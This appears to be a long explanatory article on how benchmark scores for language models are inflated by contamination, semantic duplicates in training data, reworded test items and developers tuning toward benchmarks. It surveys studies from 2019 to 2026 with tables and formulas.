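$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}.$$

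Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50 percent on 24 to 30 tasks, with Fable 5 reaching 98 percent on its highest. Eight other models never exceeded 50 percent. *SWE Atlas* (2026) had experts rewrite its task descriptions, and successful solutions did not look like copies of the originals. How much a model recites therefore depends on both the model and how the test presents the task, so it is hard to correct a leaderboard for contamination by lowering every score by the same amount.

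### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks. Its own probing had found less contamination there, and no model had recited a complete fix. The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. AI agents working with a human reviewer judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

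OpenAI named no successor benchmark this time, The Decoder reported, and Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed". Developers knew about the problem while they were still publishing the scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes a note in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro, and a similar footnote from Anthropic.

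Companies can avoid leaks by writing tests and keeping them private. OpenAI did this with Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside the company can check such a number. A compromise is to publish a sample and hide the rest. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 new change requests for public projects, each with an unpublished reference solution, and released only 24 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 percent, a gap that isn't statistically significant. Models have no public fixes to remember, but the projects themselves are public, so familiar names may still help.

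### The same problem in different words

Keeping a test hidden does not protect it if the training data contain other problems with the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues call such problems semantic duplicates. They count a training example as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the two look.

For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string such as 11000010001. A text in the training data of the model Olmo 3 includes the problem of finding the largest sum of any unbroken stretch in a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same, and a well-known algorithm solves both. The two texts share almost no wording, so a filter that matches words would miss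 the overlap.

Ganhotra cites a 2024 paper by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found that models did far better on the MBPP and HumanEval (another set of short Python exercises) items most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32 to 62.5 percent. But common exercises are likely to be both easy and widespread online, so some gap would appear even if the similar texts had taught the models nothing. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that deliberately adds duplicates to the training data.

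### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, and a 1 percent random sample of the much larger pretraining data. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text.

They first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For a test item with list $u$ and a training text with list $v$, they calculated the cosine similarity,

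$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they took up to 100 candidates per item from the most similar 0.1 percent of each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each pair was a semantic duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it had flagged.

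Every MBPP item and 75.9 percent of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among their 100 closest matches per dataset. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. In 63.2 percent of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the problem statements differed but the algorithm was the same. Another 15.3 percent were nearly word-for-word copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs that posed the same task. But it missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training example. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates. The researchers call their results lower bounds because the judge missed duplicates more often than it wrongly accepted non-duplicates, and because they did not search most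 of the pretraining data.

Even a low error rate in the judge can inflate the contamination figure, because one match among many candidates is enough to count an item as contaminated. A judge that wrongly accepts 1 percent of non-duplicates has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one in a set of 100. The second check presumably removed many such errors. They hardly affect the result for MBPP, because about 90 percent of its items had a duplicate as their closest match. Only 28.4 percent of CodeForces items did, so the 76 percent figure for CodeForces depends much more on the judge's accuracy.

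The team also tested developers' published filters on the duplicates it had found. The most effective filter removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs, and no single filter removed even 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.87 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57 percent of the MBPP pairs. These results may understate what the filters can catch, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data and may have removed some of the easier duplicates. Even so, a developer can apply the standard filters in good faith and leave nearly all the semantic duplicates in place.

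Olmo 3's training data also contained exact copies of test questions. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. At least 49.5 percent of its items appeared word for word in the data for reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The developers had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model, and have since fixed the error. The score rose from 18 to 28.4 percent in an earlier stage, where the search found no duplicates, and by only another 4.5 points, to 32.9 percent, in the contaminated stage.

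### What training on duplicates does

To measure how test questions in training data affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the seen items, and tested it on the original items from both halves. The duplicates were exact copies in some runs and versions rewritten by an AI model or a program in others. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training examples. Each benchmark also had a control, a different test of a supposedly related ability.

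The third benchmark was MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries. Software generates each long story from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity, and the model has to say which of two suspects committed the murder. The team could therefore make a semantic duplicate by keeping the tree and generating a new story from it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and duplicates | Before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control before and after |
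|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | TrueDetective, 28.3 to 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | TrueDetective, 28.3 to 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC-Challenge, 50.1 to 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | ARC-Challenge, 50.1 to 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval, 55.3 to 49.2 |
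| MBPP, semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval, 55.3 to 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model never trained on the unseen half or its duplicates, so it can't have remembered those answers. It must have learned something that works on MuSR mysteries in general, such as how their stories are put together or which clues usually matter. Training on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR barely changed the score, so reading about similar subjects was not enough.

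On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies added 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, as expected from memorisation. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain could be noise. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that these puzzles were too different from the originals. Half of ZebraLogic was also already in Olmo 3's training data, so its "unseen" half was not really unseen.

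Duplicates are rare in real training data. The team estimated the rate from MBPP, where 40 percent of the candidates from the most similar 0.1 percent of texts were duplicates. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. They then took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 with semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of 125 seen items. They trained three small models on this mixture and also on the original examples for comparison. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen half was as follows.

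| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the one for Olmo 3 only barely is. That model's two versions were level after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean version falling to chance, which is 50 percent with two suspects.

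The rate of 4 in 10,000 is probably high for training data as a whole. MBPP's test set has 257 items, so at that rate about a tenth of all training examples would duplicate some MBPP item, unless many examples duplicate several items at once. That may be realistic for collections of coding exercises but hardly for general web text. The team found no natural duplicates of MuSR itself in the data it searched. The experiment shows how duplicates at this rate affect scores, but not which benchmarks are duplicated that often in real training data.

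It also shows why soft contamination is hard to detect from scores. After training on exact copies, Qwen3.5 scored 100 percent on the seen half and 75.0 percent on the unseen half. An evaluator who had kept some items secret would notice that gap. After training on semantic duplicates instead, it scored 77.6 percent on the seen half and 74.7 percent on the unseen half. The evaluator would then see little difference, even though both scores overstated how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of problem.

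### Is the generalization shallow?

How far a gain on unseen items extends determines whether it is a problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" when it reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The controls, which check whether gains go further, are the weakest part of the study.

For MuSR, the control was TrueDetective, another set of detective mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on it, close to the roughly 24 percent expected from guessing. Scores on a test this hard can stay flat even if the model has become somewhat better at solving mysteries. Qwen3, however, improved modestly on TrueDetective after training on MuSR duplicates. ZebraLogic's control was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, so there was little reason to expect that getting better at logic puzzles would help. HumanEval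 is the only control that both resembles its target and was well within the model's ability. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised HumanEval scores by 11.7 points, more than it raised scores on MBPP itself.

So the study has much better evidence that duplicates can raise scores on unseen items than that the improvement extends no further. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect, and recommend that developers report a related benchmark beside each main one, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. They consider the gains on benchmarks partly shallow but real, and caution against reading their results as debunking language models' abilities.

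The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Larger models might learn more general methods from the same duplicates, but they might also need fewer duplicates to learn methods that work only on one test. Their training data are also larger and contain more deliberate rephrasing. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading models can run the same search on their training data, so the size of the effect on their scores is unknown.

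The word "contamination" is open to dispute when the duplicate is a standard algorithm. A student who has learned how to find the largest sum in a list hasn't cheated. Some developers aim to cover every common task in training, and for a user with a common task it makes no difference whether the model has seen a hundred problems like it. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but argue that developers who do this should say so, because a score on the kinds of problems a model was trained on doesn't show how it would do on a kind missing from its training data.

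## Do scores hold up when the questions are new or reworded?

Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading models, but they can write test questions that are not in it. They can then compare a model's scores on the original and changed questions that test the same skill. A model that relied on having seen the original questions should do worse on the changed ones.

Researchers change items in three ways. Starting with the problem in which Maya buys 4 packs of 12 pencils and gives away 9, they can write a new problem of the same kind, such as one about bus tickets. They can keep the structure and swap the names and numbers, so that Omar buys 6 packs of 15 and gives away 20. Or they can keep the facts and change only the wording: "Maya gave away 9 pencils after buying 4 packs of 12. How many remain?" A model that had only memorised the answer, 39, would get Omar's problem wrong but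 might still get the reworded one right.

A lower score on the changed items can have several causes:

$$\text{drop} = \text{lost familiarity} + \text{extra difficulty} + \text{chance}$$

When a model scores lower on new or reworded questions, the drop shows that the old score was inflated only if it happened because the questions were less familiar. Most disputes about these studies are over whether the changed questions were also harder, or whether the drop was just noise.

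### New questions of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried hard to make their new test no more difficult than GSM8K. Their company, Scale AI, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. The writers aimed for the same mix of short and long solutions as in GSM8K. The team removed problems on which a second solver got a different answer, then removed more until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

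People could hardly tell the new problems from the GSM8K ones. When they saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time did about equally well on both sets. With tests of this size, a gap of up to about 3 points could be due to chance for a model that scores around 80 percent. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, which it can't have memorised.

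The leading models may have held up because their developers filtered the training data better, or because strong models learn the method even if they have also seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it in training, tended to have larger drops in score. But the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

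*MMLU-CF* shows that a lower score on a replacement test can look like a sign of contamination when the new test is also harder. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,000 other questions from the web to replace it and kept half of them secret. GPT-4o scored 88.0 percent on MMLU and 73.4 percent on the secret half. Contamination may not explain the whole 14.6-point drop, because the team deliberately picked harder questions after models got close to the maximum on MMLU. The team also altered the questions in three steps and measured the effect of each.

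| Questions | GPT-4o's score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | |
| New questions, unaltered | 79.8% | −8.2 |
| Also rephrased | 78.6% | −1.2 |
| Also with the options in a new order | 77.9% | −0.7 |
| Also with "None of the other choices" as an option in many questions | 73.4% | −4.5 |

Rephrasing and reordering don't change a question's difficulty, and together they lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points. The "none of the other choices" option makes questions harder for anyone, because the solver can no longer just pick the most plausible answer. The first 8.2 points of GPT-4o's drop combine the effect of harder questions with the loss of whatever it had gained from familiarity with MMLU, and the design can't separate the two. Other models that had scored above 80 percent on MMLU lost 13 to 19 points, as one would expect if the new test were harder for everyone. A side experiment provides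 better evidence of leakage. When Zhao and colleagues made the same three alterations to MMLU itself, GPT-4o's score fell by more than it had on the new questions.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems, and most scored lower than they had on the 100 originals. The drop was clear for Gemma2-9B and the Phi-3 models but negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" rather than reason logically.

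They also worried that scores varied so much between sets of 100 problems with the same structure. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But a model that gets 80 percent of problems right has a standard error of 4 points on 100 problems, so the best and worst of 50 sets could easily be 18 points apart by chance. A pupil who makes careless slips would show a similar spread. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the Apple study to show why evaluations need basic statistics.

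Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, so they used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, $u$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = a + b \cdot \text{variant} + c \cdot \gamma + u_{\text{template}}$$

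Here "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, so $b$ measures the effect of changing the problem. $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem (the team also centred it on the average, which doesn't affect the comparison). For Maya's 12, 4 and 9, it is about 2.6. With 36, 14 and 75, it would be about 4.6, although the steps are the same.

Without the $\gamma$ term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the numbers close to GSM8K's, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained larger ones. After they accounted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. At least some of the original drop therefore came from difficulty with arithmetic on larger numbers rather than with working out what to calculate.

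The other models may still have been affected, since 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points. Many models' scores moved in the same direction, but this could be because they all took the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easier numbers, all the scores would tend to drop together.

### Details that don't matter

GSM-Symbolic found that adding an irrelevant detail to each problem lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.0 percent and Phi-3-mini's by over 65 percentage points. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

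*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with newer models. Apple had not released its problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote details meant to be irrelevant for 945 problems. Accuracy again fell sharply for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but many of the details were arguably relevant. One problem mentioned that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the player's total. GPT-5.5 then checked all the details and kept the 117 problems where the added detail clearly didn't affect the answer. One such detail was a discount for buying more items than the customer wanted. On these problems, the three models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

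This is good evidence that much of the drop came from ambiguous questions. It is less conclusive about the rest, because a model decided which details were irrelevant. If GPT-5.5 tended to subtract the small kiwis, it might label that detail ambiguous and so remove problems that models fail. Opus 4.6 also checked the problems and kept 36 percent of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent. The drop disappeared with either selection, but human judgments would have been stronger evidence.

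### The same question in other words

A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured what happens across many. They call the share of wordings that a model answers correctly the accessibility of a question, $A_q$. Averaging over all questions gives the chance that a model succeeds on every one of $k$ wordings, and the chance that it succeeds on at least one:

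$$\text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q[A_q^k], \qquad \text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q[1-(1-A_q)^k]$$

Suppose two models both average 60 percent accuracy across different wordings of the same questions. Model A always answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, regardless of wording, and always fails the rest. Model B has a 0.6 chance of success on each wording of every question. Over five independent wordings, B gets a question right every time with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$ and at least once with probability $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$.

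| | Average score | Right on all five wordings | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | about 8% | about 99% |

Model A is the better choice if nobody will check the answers, but Model B is better if a program can check them, as with software that has to pass tests, because the user can rephrase the question and try again.

Faghih and colleagues tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks. One model reworded the questions and two others checked that the meaning stayed the same. People agreed with those checks in about 97 to 98 percent of sampled cases. For a typical model, the result depended on the wording for 20 to 24 percent of GSM8K questions and 37 percent of MMLU questions. This was more than ordinary randomness, since in 11 of 12 comparisons a model's answers differed more often across wordings than across repeats of the same wording.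 On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent when it changed.

Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, 53 percent swapped places depending on whether a model had to answer at least one of five wordings correctly (Access) or all five (Reliable). The arithmetic partly explains these swaps. With two wordings, Access and Reliable always add up to twice the average, so if two models have exactly the same average, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. Only 11 of the pairs swapped places with gaps of more than 2 points on both measures. The largest swap was between two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. On MMLU, the older version scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable and 9.3 points lower on Access.

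However, rewording hardly changes the broad order of models. Rankings based on the usual single wording correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 with rankings based on the average over wordings. A leaderboard can therefore rank models roughly correctly even if users can learn little from it about how often a particular model will fail. Most of the models tested were small or fairly old, and the main comparison left extended reasoning switched off, so the leading models may be less sensitive to rewording.

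### When the answer has to fit a form

Two models with almost the same score can also respond very differently to instructions about how to write the answer. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 percent when they could write freely. Fan then required answers in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and the result. Sonnet still scored 88.7 percent, but Haiku dropped to 52.5 percent.

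Haiku's score dropped mostly because it writes much longer solutions than Sonnet, and 49 percent of its JSON answers hit the length limit before they were finished. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0 percent. The test harness sets the limit, so the low score was partly due to the test set-up. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent even though none of its answers hit the limit. When Fan let models solve the problem first and fill in the form afterwards, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini regained 80 to 87 percent of what they had lost.

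The contrast between Sonnet and Haiku is less certain than it looks, because Sonnet scored 93 percent on the JSON test in one batch but only 60 and 63 percent when Fan repeated it later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company was serving the model, since Sonnet's other results stayed stable. If that is wrong, Sonnet may be sensitive to the format too. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 went from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

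### Larger versions of the same problem

A program can generate problems of any size that follow the same rule, which lets researchers find the size at which a model starts to fail. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) does this with problems about people standing in a line. The model reads sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, and must say whether one person is in front of another. A matching version describes the same line but rewords some of the sentences ("Bob is behind Amy"). Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it gets both versions right at every size.

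With four people, GPT-4.1 got both versions right on 97.0 percent of pairs. With 1,024 people, it scored 77.5 percent on the original version but got both right on only 56.8 percent of pairs. Unrelated errors on the two versions would have given about 53 percent, so a right answer on one only weakly predicted a right answer on the other. Accuracy also varied with vocabulary. Over all sizes, GPT-4.1 scored 93.1 percent on "in front of" and "behind" but 70.9 percent on "left" and "right", where it answered "yes" too often.

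More recent models do far better when they can reason at length. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 99.9 percent on the original version and 99.4 percent on the matching one, averaged over all sizes up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0 percent on the original and 65.0 percent on the matching version. Jiang and Zhai also presented the problems differently at that size, so the longer line may not be why the scores fell.

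It is also unclear how much reasoning the task requires. The question is always about the two ends of the line, and nobody stands in front of the first person. A solver can therefore answer by finding one sentence about that person, without following the chain, so mistakes on long lists may come from failing to find that sentence.

The best-known study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They compared reasoning models with standard ones, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on puzzles that can be made larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or travellers. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, which Shojaee and colleagues took as evidence that reasoning models have the same fundamental limits as standard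 ones.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to its human co-author, disputes that conclusion. Models had to write out every move, and some answers were too long for them to finish. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

The disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, shows why a sudden collapse needn't mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Moving $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, or 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. A solver that knows the method perfectly but slips on one move in a thousand would finish eight disks without an error 77 percent of the time, ten disks 36 percent of the time and twelve disks less than 2 percent of the time, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Writing a short program to list the moves would also show a better grasp of the puzzle than copying out 4,095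 of them.

These objections explain only part of the collapse. They don't apply to solvable puzzles with short solutions, and making few slips over a long task is itself a valuable ability. But the study's models date from early 2025 or before, and failing to carry out thousands of moves without tools is weak evidence about how today's models handle hard problems in general.

### What a drop shows about reasoning

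If the changed items are no harder than the old ones, a clear drop means that something other than the intended skill was raising the old score, by roughly the size of the drop. On GSM1k the drop was at most 8 points, so even the worst-affected models got most of their score in a way that also worked on unfamiliar problems. The cause can't be identified from the drop alone. In the cases above, possible causes included memorised text, larger numbers, ambiguous questions and a limit on length.

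A drop in scores on new or reworded questions also doesn't show that a model only imitates familiar text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested that claim with invented languages. They described unusual rules to the models, such as how to translate into a made-up language, and gave no examples of correct output. Familiar word patterns often lead to wrong answers here, so a model has to use the content of the instructions. The team ran each rule 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two configurations of Qwen. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied a lot between models, and Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models understand language as people do. But a few clear successes are enough to refute the claim that models can only reproduce surface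 patterns.

A high score on new items doesn't prove that a model can reason generally, because training on semantic duplicates can also raise scores on unseen items of the same kind. This happened in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments with murder mysteries. To find out whether a model can solve problems it wasn't prepared for, evaluators have to test it on different kinds of problems, not just new items.

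## What happens to a score when developers aim at the benchmark?

Developers can raise a benchmark score without training on any of the benchmark's items. They can train the model on thousands of similar tasks, test many versions of it and release the one that scores best, or publish only its best results. Repeatedly adjusting a model or its training to raise a particular score is called hill-climbing.

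The usual worry about aiming at a benchmark is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version was a little more cautious. He said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this version at the start.

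A score on word problems depends on reasoning, familiarity with the format, and luck. As long as nobody is trying to raise the score, models that reason better will mostly score higher. Once developers do try, they will use whatever raises the score with the least effort. The score is still a good measure if that means making the model better at reasoning, but not if it means teaching the model the format, which raises the score without improving reasoning.

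### Practice on the same type of task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Base models have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. The paper uses that date because around then developers began to describe practices that amount to preparing for tests. Some had mixed questions and answers into the general training text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 had chosen their mix of training data by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores.

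Models trained with more computing power usually score higher, so the comparison had to allow for that. The team fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

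Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests. Many older models rose from chance-level to respectable scores, while the newer ones gained little, as if they had already been trained on similar questions.

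Heavy practice might even out the scores of any group of models, so the team also tried to create the lead artificially. They gave copies of the older models the practice and compared them with the unpractised originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had, and the lead disappeared once the team gave both groups the practice.

They also changed the format of the questions. On ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), the evaluator normally checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it a list of options. On MMLU, the model is shown the options and has to choose one.

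| Benchmark and format | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, no list of options | 0.1 points | |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, no list of options | 1.2 points | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU, no list of options | 0.8 points | |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

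The questions are the same in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice than older models of equal computing power, without knowing more science. The result also makes leaked questions less likely to be the main cause, since a model that had memorised the answers should have had some advantage in either format.

GSM8K is different, because a model that has worked through 600,000 mathematics problems has learned something about mathematics and is the better choice for anyone who needs word problems solved. In that sense the newer models' 19-point lead was real. But it came mostly from what their developers had chosen to teach them, so it isn't good evidence that newer models learn more from the same amount of computing power. After all the models had practised, those trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the tests were still measuring something.

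Practice also affected emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and then appear rather suddenly in larger ones. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their training used about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they started to beat guessing at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about a twenty-third as many. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the number of training operations explained 63 percent of the variation in accuracy before the practice and 95 percent after it. So at least part of the sudden jump came from smaller models' trouble with the type of question.

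Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this kind of preparation as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres. The organisers didn't ban it afterwards, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for language models is to give them all the same practice before comparing them. The models in the main study are now old and had at most 70 billion parameters, but the team got similar results with 36 assistant models and on five harder benchmarks.

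### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would get 80 percent of an endless supply of similar questions right. On a 400-item benchmark, the standard error is 2 points, so the ten scores will scatter around 80. The developer releases the version with the highest score and reports that score. If the noise is independent and roughly follows a normal distribution, the reported score will on average be

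$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma m_N,$$

where $\mu$ is the true level, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, $m_N$ is 1.54, so the best score will be about 83.1.

| Versions tested | $m_N$ | Average excess with 2 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
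| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

All the versions are equally good here, so the chosen one's score would fall back to about 80 on new questions. The reported score is too high only because the developer used the same questions to choose the model and to grade it, not because anyone leaked anything or trained on the wrong data.

The versions usually do differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead is real. If true ability and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points across the ten versions, the best score will be about 4.4 points above the group's average, and about half of that lead will remain on a retest. Versions of one model also tend to fail the same items, which makes their scores less independent and reduces the inflation from picking the best one.

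### A decade of hill-climbing on ImageNet

Image recognition is a good test of how much damage aiming at a benchmark does, because researchers spent almost ten years tuning their methods on the same two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, taking new pictures from the original sources and following the original instructions for choosing and labelling them as closely as they could.

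Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. For the best ImageNet model, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. At first sight, this fits Goodhart's law.

But if tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They lost the least. On ImageNet, the relationship between the two scores was close to a straight line:

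$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

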